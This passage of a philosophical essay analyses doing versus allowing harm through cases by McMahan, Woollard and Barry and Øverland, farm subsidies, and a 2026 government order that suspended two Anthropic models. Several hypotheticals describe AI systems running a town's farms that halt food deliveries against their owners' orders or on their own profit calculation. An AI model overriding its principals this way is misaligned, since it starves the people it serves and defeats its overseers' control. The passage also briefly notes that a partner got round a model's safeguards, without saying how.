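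The disagreement is harder to resolve when Bob has parked Victor's car. Bob put the car there and the boulder hasn't reached it, so on the supply test he is only abandoning a rescue, but on Woollard's test he does harm because the car is Victor's. McMahan could reply that Bob supplied only the parking and Victor supplied the car. That reply seems right, but it requires asking what belongs to each of them.

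Suppose instead that Victor's car has no working handbrake, and Bob is holding it in place with his foot on the pedal. Bob gets out to look for help, and the car rolls away. Woollard's account then implies that Bob merely allows the death, because he withdraws only his own effort, and owning the car does not give Victor a claim to that effort.

The car might also belong to someone other than Bob or Victor. By Blair's summary, the absence of a barrier is part of the sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim, if it belongs to a third party who has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim, or if the victim has some other claim to it that does not rest on need. If the hiker parks her own car there to protect Victor, Bob does harm by taking it. The same rule explains why the jumper's enemy does harm by removing the firefighter's net. But whoever allocates the barrier must be entitled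 to do so, so if the hiker steals Bob's car and gives it to Victor as a shield, Victor gains no claim to it.

### Withdrawing help in an emergency

Woollard thinks Bob needs a better reason to remove protection than to refuse to provide it, even when the protection is his own car, because the difference between action and inaction also matters. She suggests this is because a requirement to step in makes demands on a person's body, while a requirement to leave protection in place may demand only the use of an external object.

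Requiring the owner of an automated food supply to keep it running would tie up land, machines and power, but hardly anybody's labour. The owner's freedom to end the supply would therefore be weaker than a farmer's freedom to stop working. The lorries' default setting might matter too, but on Woollard's view it would affect how good a reason the owner needs to end the supply, not whether ending it counts as doing harm.

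A critic could say that property claims lapse when lives are at stake. A man dying of thirst may drink from a stranger's well, so it is not obvious why Bob, who is also dying, should care whose car he takes. In the 2013 article, Woollard accepts that such claims can give way. If someone has a heart attack in front of me, I may have to drive them to hospital even if this seriously damages my car. The car is still mine. But she thinks that if I lost my authority over the car whenever something important was at stake, calling it mine would mean very little.

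This shows that ownership must matter in some emergencies, but not that it must matter in this one, so the verdict on Victor's car needs more support. Suppose the car is parked in a lay-by while Victor is safe at home. Bob may surely take it to the hospital and apologise later. If the same car is shielding Victor from the boulder, Bob may not take it. Victor owns the car in both cases and Bob needs it equally in both, so neither fact alone explains the difference. In the second case, however, Victor needs the car as much as Bob does, and when their needs are equal, it is reasonable for the owner to keep it.

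Ownership can therefore matter in an emergency without overriding every greater need. Woollard goes somewhat further. She thinks the constraint against doing harm should keep some force even when breaking it would save several lives. This is easy to accept when the harm is an attack on Victor's body, but less clear when Bob takes Victor's car to save five people, even though the boulder will then crush Victor.

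Ownership is a much weaker defence when the owner has less at stake. Bob wouldn't be justified in driving his own car away from Victor just to be on time for a film. Woollard told Richard Marshall in the interview *On doing and allowing harm* that people may have to make substantial sacrifices when they are personally involved in an emergency, because they are close by, are the only ones who can help, or have met the victim. Since such emergencies are rare, people mostly keep control of their belongings. For needs that never end, such as those of the world's poor, she asks for regular contributions that are smaller but not trivial.

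### The town with land and without it

Suppose the residents own the fields that feed them, but AI systems do all the work. This resembles the case in which Bob parks Victor's car. What follows is an inference from Woollard's account and McMahan's, since Woollard was not writing about automated farms.

If providing means doing the work, the AI systems are the provider. Tomorrow's food has not arrived, so on McMahan's test they merely allow the hunger, whether they leave the fields idle or cover them with solar panels. On Woollard's test, they merely allow it if they stop working and leave the fields alone, because they withhold only their own effort, like Bob taking his foot off the pedal. But they do harm if they cover the fields or send the residents' grain elsewhere, because they take what belongs to the residents.

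Owning the land therefore protects the residents from losing it, but they could still be unable to farm it. They might find someone else to do the work, though probably not before the food ran out. All this assumes that the systems were entitled to withhold their work. If a company owned the machines and had assigned them to the town, systems that stopped on their own initiative would be taking away something the company had set aside for the residents, which would probably count as harm under the clause about third parties.

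Now suppose the residents own nothing, and one company owns the fields, the lorries and the AI systems. If the company ends the supply, it merely allows the hunger on both tests. If the systems end it against the company's wishes, the tests can give different answers. If doing the work makes the systems the provider, they have withdrawn their own help. On Woollard's test they do harm, because the company was entitled to allocate the food to the town and had done so. This would give the residents no claim against the company itself, because they would be depending on its permission.

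People without land can still have claims that do not rest on need. If they have paid for tomorrow's food, it is plausibly theirs already, and the company does harm by diverting it. The two policies that Growiec and colleagues favour would protect them differently. Under one, residents would own a share in the capital, so even a government that took that share away would do harm. Under the other, they would receive tax-funded payments. This would protect them against companies and AI systems that intercepted the money, but a government that ended the payments could say it was only withdrawing its own aid. The residents could reply that the law had already made the money theirs, which is more convincing about this month's payment than about one due in ten years.

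Residents who own nothing still breathe the air and may drink from a river that nobody owns. If the AI-run economy drained that river to cool its machines, it would do harm on Woollard's account, because the residents were using the water.

The company might keep the lorries running but let the food become unsafe. In work on pregnancy, Kingma and Woollard argued that contaminating a barrier differs from standard cases of doing harm, because the victims suffer only through using the barrier. Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass*, reply that harming someone who depends on the agent can still be wrongful, even if it deserves less blame than harming someone independent. Whichever view is right about pregnancy, a company that knowingly sent out poisoned grain would seem to poison the town, and its right to withhold food does not entitle it to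 deliver food that is worse than none.

The residents might argue that they had taken the lorries for granted for years, so the empty road went against their normal presuppositions. If that were enough, even an owner who stopped the supply would do harm. But Woollard does not draw that conclusion about the villagers who had lived on the interest for a year. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a reason to be careful: if everyone expects a man to go to church on Sundays, his staying away could count as doing harm, and a rule against it would impose on him. Relying on expectations would also weaken people's protection when they needed it most. If the network had already cut off a dozen other towns, the residents would no longer take their deliveries for granted, and cutting them off would be easier to class as allowing harm.

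Even if the company merely allows the hunger, Woollard's view would probably forbid it to stop supplying the town overnight to earn more, because thousands of lives are at stake and nobody else can step in quickly. It is less clear how long the company must continue, since the town needs 7,300 tonnes of food a year and the need never ends. For a small firm, this might be most of what it produces, and it might owe the town only enough notice and help to find another supplier. For the owner of an economy that had doubled many times, the same food could be a minor regular contribution, which is the kind Woollard thinks people can owe indefinitely.

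The company's title to the land may also be questionable. Woollard told Marshall that the present division of resources results from a long history of oppression and exploitation. Even if it is best to uphold people's legal claims, she thinks this history weakens the authority of ownership and strengthens owners' obligations to prevent harm to others. A company that had acquired the town's fields through fraud, for example, would have a much weaker claim that the food was its own to withhold.

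## Trade rules and the global poor

In 2003, a New York Times editorial said that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. The subsidies made it harder for growers outside the United States to compete, though nobody had taken the farmers' land or burned their crops. Partly because of such policies, the philosopher Thomas Pogge has suggested that the leaders of affluent countries have become "hunger's willing executioners". In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland ask whether such policies kill people or only fail to prevent their deaths. They leave it to economists to measure the damage, which is difficult because cheap food hurts poor farmers who export it but helps poor people who rely on imports.

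If the policies did kill people, governments could not excuse them by pointing to the cost of giving them up, and they would owe the victims a great deal. Other people could also use proportionate force against those governments, just as they could to stop a driver who was about to run somebody over. Barry and Øverland say that critics who call subsidies lethal often overlook these implications.

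They simplify the problem into two cases about two countries, Rich and Poor. Many people in Poor could escape severe poverty by selling food to Rich. In Subsidy, Rich pays its own farmers, so Poor's farmers can't compete. In Tariff, Rich taxes food from Poor, with the same result. In both cases, a substantial number of people in Poor die because trade has fallen.

### Enabling harm

Woollard discusses three simpler cases from Barry and Øverland's book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). In their version of Push, Sue pushes a cart, which rolls down a hill and injures Bill. In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling, and Sue does not put a rock in its way. In Remove, a rock would have stopped the rolling cart, but Sue takes the rock away.

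Barry and Øverland classify the cases by two features. The first is relevant action, meaning that an explanation of how Sue was relevant to the injury refers to something she did. The second is a complete causal process, meaning an unbroken sequence from her action to the injury. Push has both features, so Sue does harm. Stay Back has neither, so she merely allows it. Remove has relevant action but no complete causal process, because the sequence that injures Bill runs through the cart and doesn't start with Sue. They call this enabling harm and treat it as a separate category.

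Barry and Øverland apply the same criteria to countries. Rich does harm if it bombs Poor's infrastructure or poisons the fish that people in Poor eat. If astronomers discovered desperately poor people on Venus and nobody on Earth helped them, Earth would merely allow their misery. The cases Subsidy and Tariff fall between doing harm and allowing it. Rich does something, but no complete causal process runs from its policy to the deaths. The policy stops trade that would have lifted people out of poverty, so Rich enables the harm.

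Pogge connects rich countries to these deaths more simply. He holds that people contribute to poverty when they uphold institutions that foreseeably produce more of it than a feasible alternative would. Barry and Øverland (2012) examine this view in *The Feasible Alternatives Thesis*, and in the paper on subsidies they test it with invented numbers. Without trade, 10,000 people in Poor die of poverty each year. Rules like those of the World Trade Organization would reduce this to 8,000, freer trade to 6,000, and a scheme designed to favour Poor to 2,000. If Rich agrees to freer trade, it prevents 4,000 deaths a year compared with no trade. Pogge's view implies that Rich would then be contributing to poverty, because the best scheme would prevent another 4,000 deaths, but that it would not be contributing if it left Poor alone.

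That would be a very odd result if contributing in Pogge's sense were as serious as killing. Rich may still have a duty to adopt the best scheme, and may be exploiting Poor if it doesn't, but these are different complaints from the one in the newspaper.

### What an enabler has to give up

Barry and Øverland hold that people must accept a greater sacrifice to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and a greater one still to avoid doing it. In their example, a runaway cart is about to crush one of your limbs, and you can stop it only with a big rock. They think you may use the rock even if Sue will die because she needed it to stop a second cart, but not if using it would crush the skull of someone sitting in a ditch. In the enabling version, the rock already lies between Sue and the second cart. They think taking it is plainly wrong too, though perhaps less wrong than crushing the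 person in the ditch. Woollard doubts that taking it is plainly wrong.

Their reason is that someone who enables harm "gives rise to cost". Barry (2019) explains in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that you give rise to cost when someone else suffers a deprivation they would have escaped if you had not been there. In the enabling case, Sue can say that she would have been fine without you, which she couldn't say if you had merely failed to save her. According to Woollard, the two philosophers ask more of people who do harm because such people have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

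Enabling looks much closer to allowing when the choice is between larger and smaller numbers of deaths. In another of Barry and Øverland's examples, 10,000 people will die of poverty in one country and 1,000 in another. A subsidy to producers in the first country would prevent all the deaths there but raise deaths in the second to 2,000. The subsidy seems justified, though very few people would accept killing 1,000 people in the second country to save 10,000 in the first.

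The reasons against enabling harm also vary in strength. Someone who sells weapons to a murderous regime needs a far better excuse than someone who ducks a bullet that then hits the person behind. Barry and Øverland think subsidies and tariffs can resemble ducking, for instance when a government fears for its own food supply. But they don't conclude that existing policies are acceptable. Governments would probably save money by ending farm subsidies, and the other drawbacks of ending them are likely to be smaller than supporters of the subsidies say.

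### What people say about the carts

Philosophers disagree about cases like Remove, and Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), tested whether other people do too. They ran three experiments, each with 240 American users of Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Besides Push, Stay Back and Remove, they used Interpose, in which someone puts down a rock that blocks the victim's escape from the cart. Each case had a culpable version, in which the agent knew about the victim and could easily have spared him, and an innocent version, in which the agent could not have known. Each participant read only one version of one case, so 30 people judged each version in each experiment.

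Participants in the first experiment had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". Those in the second could also choose "enabling harm". Those in the third rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the agent should compensate the victim.

| Case | Chose "allowing" over "doing" | Chose "enabling" when offered all three | Mean support for compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
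| Push, innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Interpose, culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Stay Back, culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stay Back, innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |

The first experiment supports the claim that people find it hard to classify Remove and Interpose as either doing or allowing harm. The evidence that people place these cases in a third category is weaker. Answers for the culpable version of Remove were split almost evenly, with 37% choosing enabling, 33% doing and 30% allowing. More than half chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push, the standard example of doing harm. Some participants may have used the word for harm they didn't want to blame anyone for, although this wouldn't explain why 53% chose it for the culpable version of Interpose.

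Participants thought that people who knowingly enabled harm owed about as much compensation as those who knowingly did it, while people who innocently enabled harm owed about as little as those who innocently allowed it. Enabling was therefore not treated as halfway between doing and allowing. If judgements about one man and a cart carry over to policy, a government that changed its trade rules knowing that people would starve would be among those who knowingly enabled harm.

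The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of whether ordinary people's use of a third category would show that philosophers need one. The experiments do not test McMahan's and Woollard's views, because none of the cases specifies who owned the rock, and Remove does not specify who put it there. On those views, participants should disagree about Remove, since each could have imagined a different owner or none. A version in which the victim had brought his own rock would have been a better test.

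### Who has a claim to the barrier

Woollard finds the idea of enabling useful but treats it as a kind of allowing. She also thinks that removing a barrier can count as doing harm, as when Bob drives Victor's car away. To judge a trade agreement, she would therefore ask who has a non-need-based claim to whatever was protecting the poor. The affluent countries' behaviour looks much like doing harm if the poor have that claim, and more like merely allowing harm if the affluent countries have it.

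She also questions the emphasis on physical processes. An internet bank transfer or a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence, even though nobody could trace energy from it to a victim. Barry and Øverland said they did not want to extend their analysis to such cases. But tariffs and subsidies are laws and payments, so it is hard to see how Barry and Øverland can exclude these cases and still be confident that no complete causal process connects Rich to the deaths.

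Barry replies that Bob enables harm whichever car he takes. Taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights, but one act can be worse than another and still belong to the same category. For example, refusing an easy rescue is worse than refusing one in which you would lose both legs, but both refusals allow harm. Barry wants a distinction that people can draw before they do any moral thinking, so he does not base it on property rights.

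Barry does not keep ownership out of his account altogether. Enabling harm is supposed to matter more than allowing it because the victim would have been better off without the enabler. If Bob had never been on the hillside but his car had, Victor would have lived. If the car had been absent too, the boulder would have killed him. So to say whether Victor would have been better off without Bob, we need to know whether Bob's belongings disappear with him. Barry can still classify the case without asking who owns the car, but his reason for treating it as worse than allowing harm seems to depend on the answer.

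Woollard's question may also help answer whether tariffs are worse than subsidies, which Barry and Øverland leave open. They note that a subsidy helps some producers, while a tariff obstructs others. Woollard's account could give a firmer reason to think tariffs are worse. A government that pays a subsidy uses its own country's money. A government that imposes a tariff comes between a farmer who owns some grain and a customer who wants to buy it with their own money, which looks more like moving Victor's car. The government could answer that it is entitled to control access to its market, but whether that is true depends on how much authority a state should have over what its citizens buy.

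### Hanser and Hall

Matthew Hanser calls cases like these "preventing people from being saved". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes this from both doing and allowing harm, but thinks it is morally no worse than allowing harm if other things are equal. Other things are not equal if the victim needs resources that belong to someone other than the agent.

Barry and Øverland object that Rich would then owe Poor no more than Earth would owe the people of Venus. They imagine that John moves a rock that was protecting Jack and uses it to save two others. Jack can complain that he was in no danger until John came along. Someone John merely failed to rescue could not make that complaint. This is a good reason to think enabling can be worse than allowing. But the complaint is stronger if Jack had some claim to the rock, and much weaker if John had only just put it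 there.

Ownership matters even more in Hall's *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources* (2008). Hall thinks that denying people resources is morally distinct from standard cases of doing and allowing harm, whether or not it also counts as one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that earlier accounts never showed that denying someone a resource has anything significant in common with failing to act. He also argues that the moral status of a denial depends on who has a right to the resource, while that of standard doings and allowings does not.

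Hall traces constraints against attacking people to pre-political rights, but not constraints against denying them resources, because a political society can distribute resources in various ways. If he is right, whether Rich wrongs Poor depends partly on which property rules are just, so studying carts and boulders isn't enough to decide it. Someone who believes in strong rights of free exchange would probably condemn the tariff but allow a merchant to turn away customers who couldn't pay. Someone who believes that everyone is entitled to a share of the world's resources might condemn the merchant but accept a tariff that protected poor workers. They could disagree in this way while agreeing on every fact, including who did what and who died.

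### When the town can no longer buy food

Suppose the people of the town buy their food with a state payment of ten credits each a day, and a day's food costs six. Then the rules of exchange change and the price rises to fifteen. Nobody has emptied their cupboards or turned back a lorry, and the lorries would still come if anyone could pay. What follows is an inference from accounts that philosophers developed for other purposes.

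The government might have caused the rise by subsidising computing, so that data centres outbid farms for land and power. This is very close to Subsidy. Barry and Øverland would say that the government enables the hunger, while on Woollard's account the government probably only allows it, provided the money was the government's to spend. Or the government might leave the price at six but pass a law that bars the network from selling to anyone except registered businesses. The residents can pay and the company wants to sell to them, so the law resembles Tariff, and on Woollard's account it would be closer to doing harm.

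The company could also change the terms itself, by accepting only credits that machines earn for computing. The residents would keep their money but could no longer buy food with it. Owning money doesn't entitle them to have a particular seller accept it, much as owning the car without a handbrake didn't entitle Victor to Bob's foot on the pedal. So on Woollard's account, the company merely allows the hunger if the food is its own. On Hall's view, the answer depends on whether just rules would let the only supplier within reach refuse people's money. It is hard to think of a plausible theory of justice that would let it do so without notice.

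McMahan's word "provider" fits these cases badly, because people who buy bread are not receiving aid from the baker. If anything protected the residents, it was the rules that let them exchange their payment for food. The providers of that protection would be whoever made and enforced the rules, who need not be the AI systems that grow the food or the company that owns the fields. In a democracy, the providers would include the residents themselves, as voters.

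Sometimes nobody decides to change the terms. Hundreds of firms might each bid a little more for farmland, and no single bid would make the difference to the town. Barry discusses a similar problem in which ten countries vote on trade rules that harm the poor. Eight vote to keep the rules, so no single vote is necessary, but he holds all eight responsible. But he thinks people can more easily justify joining in when they know they make no difference. A firm that needed the land to make medicine could appeal to this, but one that wanted slightly cheaper computing probably couldn't.

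The company might also argue that it gives rise to no cost, since the residents would starve anyway if it had vanished last night. But if it had never come to the town, they might still be growing their own food. Applying Barry's test requires choosing a date from which to imagine the company gone, and the earlier date seems fairer if the company replaced the town's farms. With the later date, a supplier could make people depend on it and then claim to be only a bystander when they go hungry.

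If those who changed the rules did enable the hunger, Barry and Øverland would ask what it would have cost them to avoid it. One way would have been to reserve 20 tonnes of food a day for the town at the old price. In an economy large enough to outbid 10,000 people for food, that small cost could hardly justify letting them starve.

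## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026: developers and owners as providers

In Impoverished Village, McMahan treats the donor as the provider even though her accountant arranged the gift by mistake. People can evidently provide aid through someone else without doing anything or even knowing about it.

Providers can also withdraw aid through someone else. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes a case in which you keep a dying man alive by having him connected to your body, then ask a doctor to disconnect you. McMahan thinks the doctor may only be letting the man die, even though he never provided the aid he removes, because he acts on your behalf. If the doctor disconnected you without your permission, he would be killing the man.

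In an AI-run economy, whoever stops the town's food supply will almost certainly do it through a machine. Under McMahan's test, a lot then depends on whether the machine was acting for the provider.

### The accountant who cancels the gift

Suppose the donor does want to help the village, and the accountant cancels the payment because he dislikes the villagers. The money is hers and she did not authorise him to withhold it, so on McMahan's test he does harm. His power of attorney is no defence, because it only allows him to move her money for her purposes.

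It is harder to judge an accountant who cancels the gift because he can see the donor is about to miss a mortgage payment. He has not asked her, but he expects her to agree. It would be odd if the answer she would have given determined whether he had killed the villagers or merely let them die. A better test is whether she had left decisions of this kind to him. If she had, he acted for her even if he misjudged her wishes.

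Teams raise the same issue. McMahan excuses the second firefighter for moving the net because the two firefighters act together, and presumably either may decide where the net is most useful. A firefighter who took the net home for his children to use would not be acting for the team, even though he belonged to it.

The town's AI systems are in the accountant's position if a company owns the farms and lorries and has put the systems in charge of them. If the company tells the systems to stop the deliveries and they do, the company withdraws its own aid and merely allows the hunger. If the company has told them to keep delivering and they stop anyway, they do harm, because like the spiteful accountant they remove aid that someone else was providing. These verdicts are inferences, since McMahan was not writing about machines, and they leave aside whether a machine can hold permissions of its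 own.

The most likely case is somewhere in between. The company tells the systems to earn as much as they can, nobody mentions the town, and the systems calculate that feeding it is a poor use of the land. They are acting on the company's behalf when they stop the lorries, because the company left decisions about the land to them and told them what to aim for. The company might protest that it never ordered them to let anyone go hungry, but it would have a better excuse if it had also told them never to cut off a town and they had ignored the instruction.

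The owners' reaction also matters. In an example from Quinn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are riding a train to save some drowning people when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't, because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person, even though you have done nothing, because the train acts as your agent. You would not have killed them if you had failed to stop the train for some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

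Suppose the systems stop the lorries against orders. The owners find out the next morning but leave things as they are because they like the extra income. By Quinn's reasoning, the systems are now acting as the owners' agent, so the owners do harm. McMahan might also say that the owners have adopted the stoppage, but on his view they would then be providers withdrawing their own aid, which merely allows the hunger. It would be strange if the owners' approval could make the whole stoppage less serious. It seems more accurate to say that the systems did harm on the first day and the owners then allowed it to continue.

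### The order of 12 June

In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, withdrew an AI service on the orders of a government that was not providing it. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

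Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented and notes that the demand covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a customer later alleged in court that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

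CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic apologised to customers and said that it disagreed with the order but was complying.

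The government gave more than one reason. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, emphasised a security flaw. In Sacks's account, as summarised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

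Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. These results make the order look disproportionate, though Anthropic had an interest in the outcome.

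Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

The June case can help show who counts as stopping a supply when one party gives the order and another carries it out, but not how bad it would be to lose something people need to live. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout, and most people who lost Fable 5 lost a useful tool for less than three weeks. The town, by contrast, has no other supplier and would run out of food within days.

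### Who the remover was

Anthropic switched the models off only because the government required a licence that Anthropic did not have. To apply McMahan's test, imagine the same order with lives at stake. An official tells a hospital that he will prosecute it unless it stops treating foreign patients within 90 minutes. The hospital can't find out in time which patients are foreign, so it turns off every respirator.

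The hospital was providing the treatment, so it withdraws its own aid and merely allows the foreign patients to die. The official provided nothing, and no provider authorised him. He therefore does harm, like the intruder at the respirator, although he acts through the hospital's staff. The verdicts differ because they judge the conduct of two parties to the same event. Similarly, if a gunman forced a firefighter to take away the net, most people would call the gunman a killer but hesitate to say the same of the firefighter.

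Responsibility for the American patients' loss is harder to assign, because the order never covered them. The official could say that the hospital made that decision by itself. But he set a deadline that left no time to check, and he could easily have foreseen the result. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the real shutdown in a similar way: the government imposed the licence requirement, and the company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Both the official and the hospital seem responsible for the Americans' loss.

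The hospital could also have refused and accepted prosecution. A fine would be a poor reason to turn off respirators, even if doing so only counted as allowing harm. Far less was at stake with a software service, so it was reasonable to comply.

Persson and Savulescu would reject the two verdicts and hold that the hospital and the official both cause the deaths. They also discuss Judith Jarvis Thomson's view, at the other extreme, that someone lets a patient die only if he has a "liberty-right" to behave as he does, meaning roughly that he has no duty to behave differently. On her view, an official who had no right to give the order could not claim that he had merely let the patients die.

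Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had legal authority for its order. Export rules apply when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's source code or weights (the numbers that make up the model). Commerce might reply that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay also notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a few countries, while his order covered foreigners everywhere. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible.

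If Commerce exceeded its powers, it had no more standing to stop Anthropic's service than an intruder has to turn off a respirator. If it acted within them, it was more like a fire inspector who orders a crew to take down an unsafe net. The inspector may have an excellent reason for his order, but like the intruder, he isn't the provider, so he isn't withdrawing his own help. On McMahan's test, legal authority can help justify a removal without turning it into a way of allowing harm. If Fable was as dangerous as Sacks believed, the government could defend its order on that ground without claiming that it had merely let something happen.

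The government has since become involved before models are released. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any such requirement. The administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

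A government that approves every new model would have only a weak claim to share in providing them, since allowing a service is not the same as supplying it. But approval could weaken the customers' position on Woollard's test. If they had only ever had access on the government's conditions, the government could argue that enforcing those conditions took away nothing of theirs. That argument is much less convincing if the conditions are secret.

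### Whether the developer was the provider

Other contributors complicate Anthropic's claim to be the provider. Anthropic made the models, but Amazon is one of its major investors and supplies it with computing power. Customers could also reach Fable through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other companies made the chips and generated the electricity, and many people wrote the text that the models learned from.

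If everyone whose contribution was necessary counted as a provider, McMahan's test would excuse far too much. A power company could cut off the electricity to a hospital's respirators and say that it had only stopped giving its own help. Nobody would accept this excuse if the hospital had paid its bills, and Woollard's test explains why. The hospital had a claim to the electricity and had set it aside for the patients, so the company does harm by cutting it off. If the hospital had not paid for months and had ignored the company's warnings, the company would be closer to merely allowing the deaths, though cutting the power might still be wrong.

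The word "provider" seems better reserved for whoever has authority to decide who receives the help. In June 2026, that was Anthropic. Amazon could presumably have declined to sell Anthropic more computing power once their contract ended, but it could not have decided by itself who was allowed to use Fable.

Amazon also played a part in the events leading to the order, because its researchers wrote the report about Fable's safeguards. But Amazon did not withdraw the models by reporting a fault, since officials decided what to do about it. This is true even though Amazon, as an investor and supplier, might look like a member of the providing team, as the second firefighter is.

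Making something is also different from owning it. Suppose a manufacturer sells a respirator to a hospital but keeps a way to switch it off remotely, then does so while a patient is using it, to punish the hospital for buying a rival's scanner. The patient would already have died without the manufacturer's work, but because the manufacturer has sold the machine, it is doing harm rather than withdrawing its own help. If it had rented out the machine and the rental had ended, it would have a much better claim to be taking back what was its own.

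AI developers often rent out access to their models. Rozenshtein explains that when people use a model like Fable over the internet, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts this continuous service with the one-off transfers for which officials designed export controls. In McMahan's terms, access to a hosted model is not self-sustaining, because every answer requires further computing power. Someone who has legitimately downloaded a model's weights and runs the model on their own computer is more like a family with food in the cupboard. A developer who broke in and deleted that copy would be doing harm.

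Whether the stoppage counts as doing harm or allowing it could therefore depend on a contract between two companies. Suppose one company owns the town's farms and another developed the models that run them. If the developer sold copies of the models outright and then disables them, it does harm. If it rents them out by the month, it can stop the farms by not renewing, which would probably count as allowing harm under both McMahan's test and Woollard's. The residents would go hungry in either case, and most of them would never have seen the contract. A town that depended on automated farms would have good reason to insist that the farms' owner also own the software.

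Being the provider is also no defence when a sudden stop creates new dangers. Persson and Savulescu imagine a machine that gives a dying patient a drug to which his body adapts so completely that, if someone stops it, he dies quickly of shock rather than of his disease. They think whoever stops the drug clearly causes his death, because the withdrawal produces a new cause of death. In the town, a similar case might be a network that also controls a dam. If the developer switched the network off without warning and the dam flooded the streets, people would drown in water the network had been holding back. But they would be in that danger only because someone had built the dam and handed it to a machine, and whoever did that could not plead that it had only stopped helping.

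The developer's claim also assumes that a maker owns what its creation produces, which would be much less obvious if the creation were a person.

### What payment changes

McMahan's providers give aid, but many of Anthropic's customers were paying for its models. One of them, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order.

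Legion sued the government, not Anthropic, which fits Woollard's account well. If Legion had bought access, it had a claim that did not rest on need, and the government took away something Legion was entitled to use. The strength of that claim depends on the contract, because customers have bought much less than they may think if the supplier has reserved the right to suspend the service at any time.

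Buyers also have a claim only to what they have bought. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in several paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of the weekly usage limit. After that, subscribers needed usage credits. Hardly anyone would say that Anthropic harmed its subscribers by ending the offer on the date it had announced. That charge would be more plausible if Anthropic had taken away access they had already paid for.

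In the same way, the town's residents have a claim to the food they have paid for, but if the company delivers all of it and then refuses to sell them more, it probably only allows their hunger. The company might try to stop before delivering everything by offering a refund. A refund usually settles the matter in an ordinary shop because the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere, but when the town has only one supplier, residents can't use the money to buy food, so the refund doesn't replace what they bought.

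Payment also affects how far the company can describe future deliveries as aid. McMahan counted the respirator as continuing aid because of its continuing cost to the provider. Suppose each resident pays six credits a day. If the company could earn the same from another use of its land, feeding the town costs it nothing overall. If it could earn fifteen credits per resident, feeding the town costs it nine credits per resident, or 90,000 a day, and only that amount looks anything like a gift.

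A company that stops selling to people who cover its full costs is refusing to trade with them. It may still be allowing harm rather than doing it, because customers do not usually have a claim to next month's goods. But it cannot justify stopping by pointing to the cost of continuing, because its customers cover that cost.

### Who answers for an automated system

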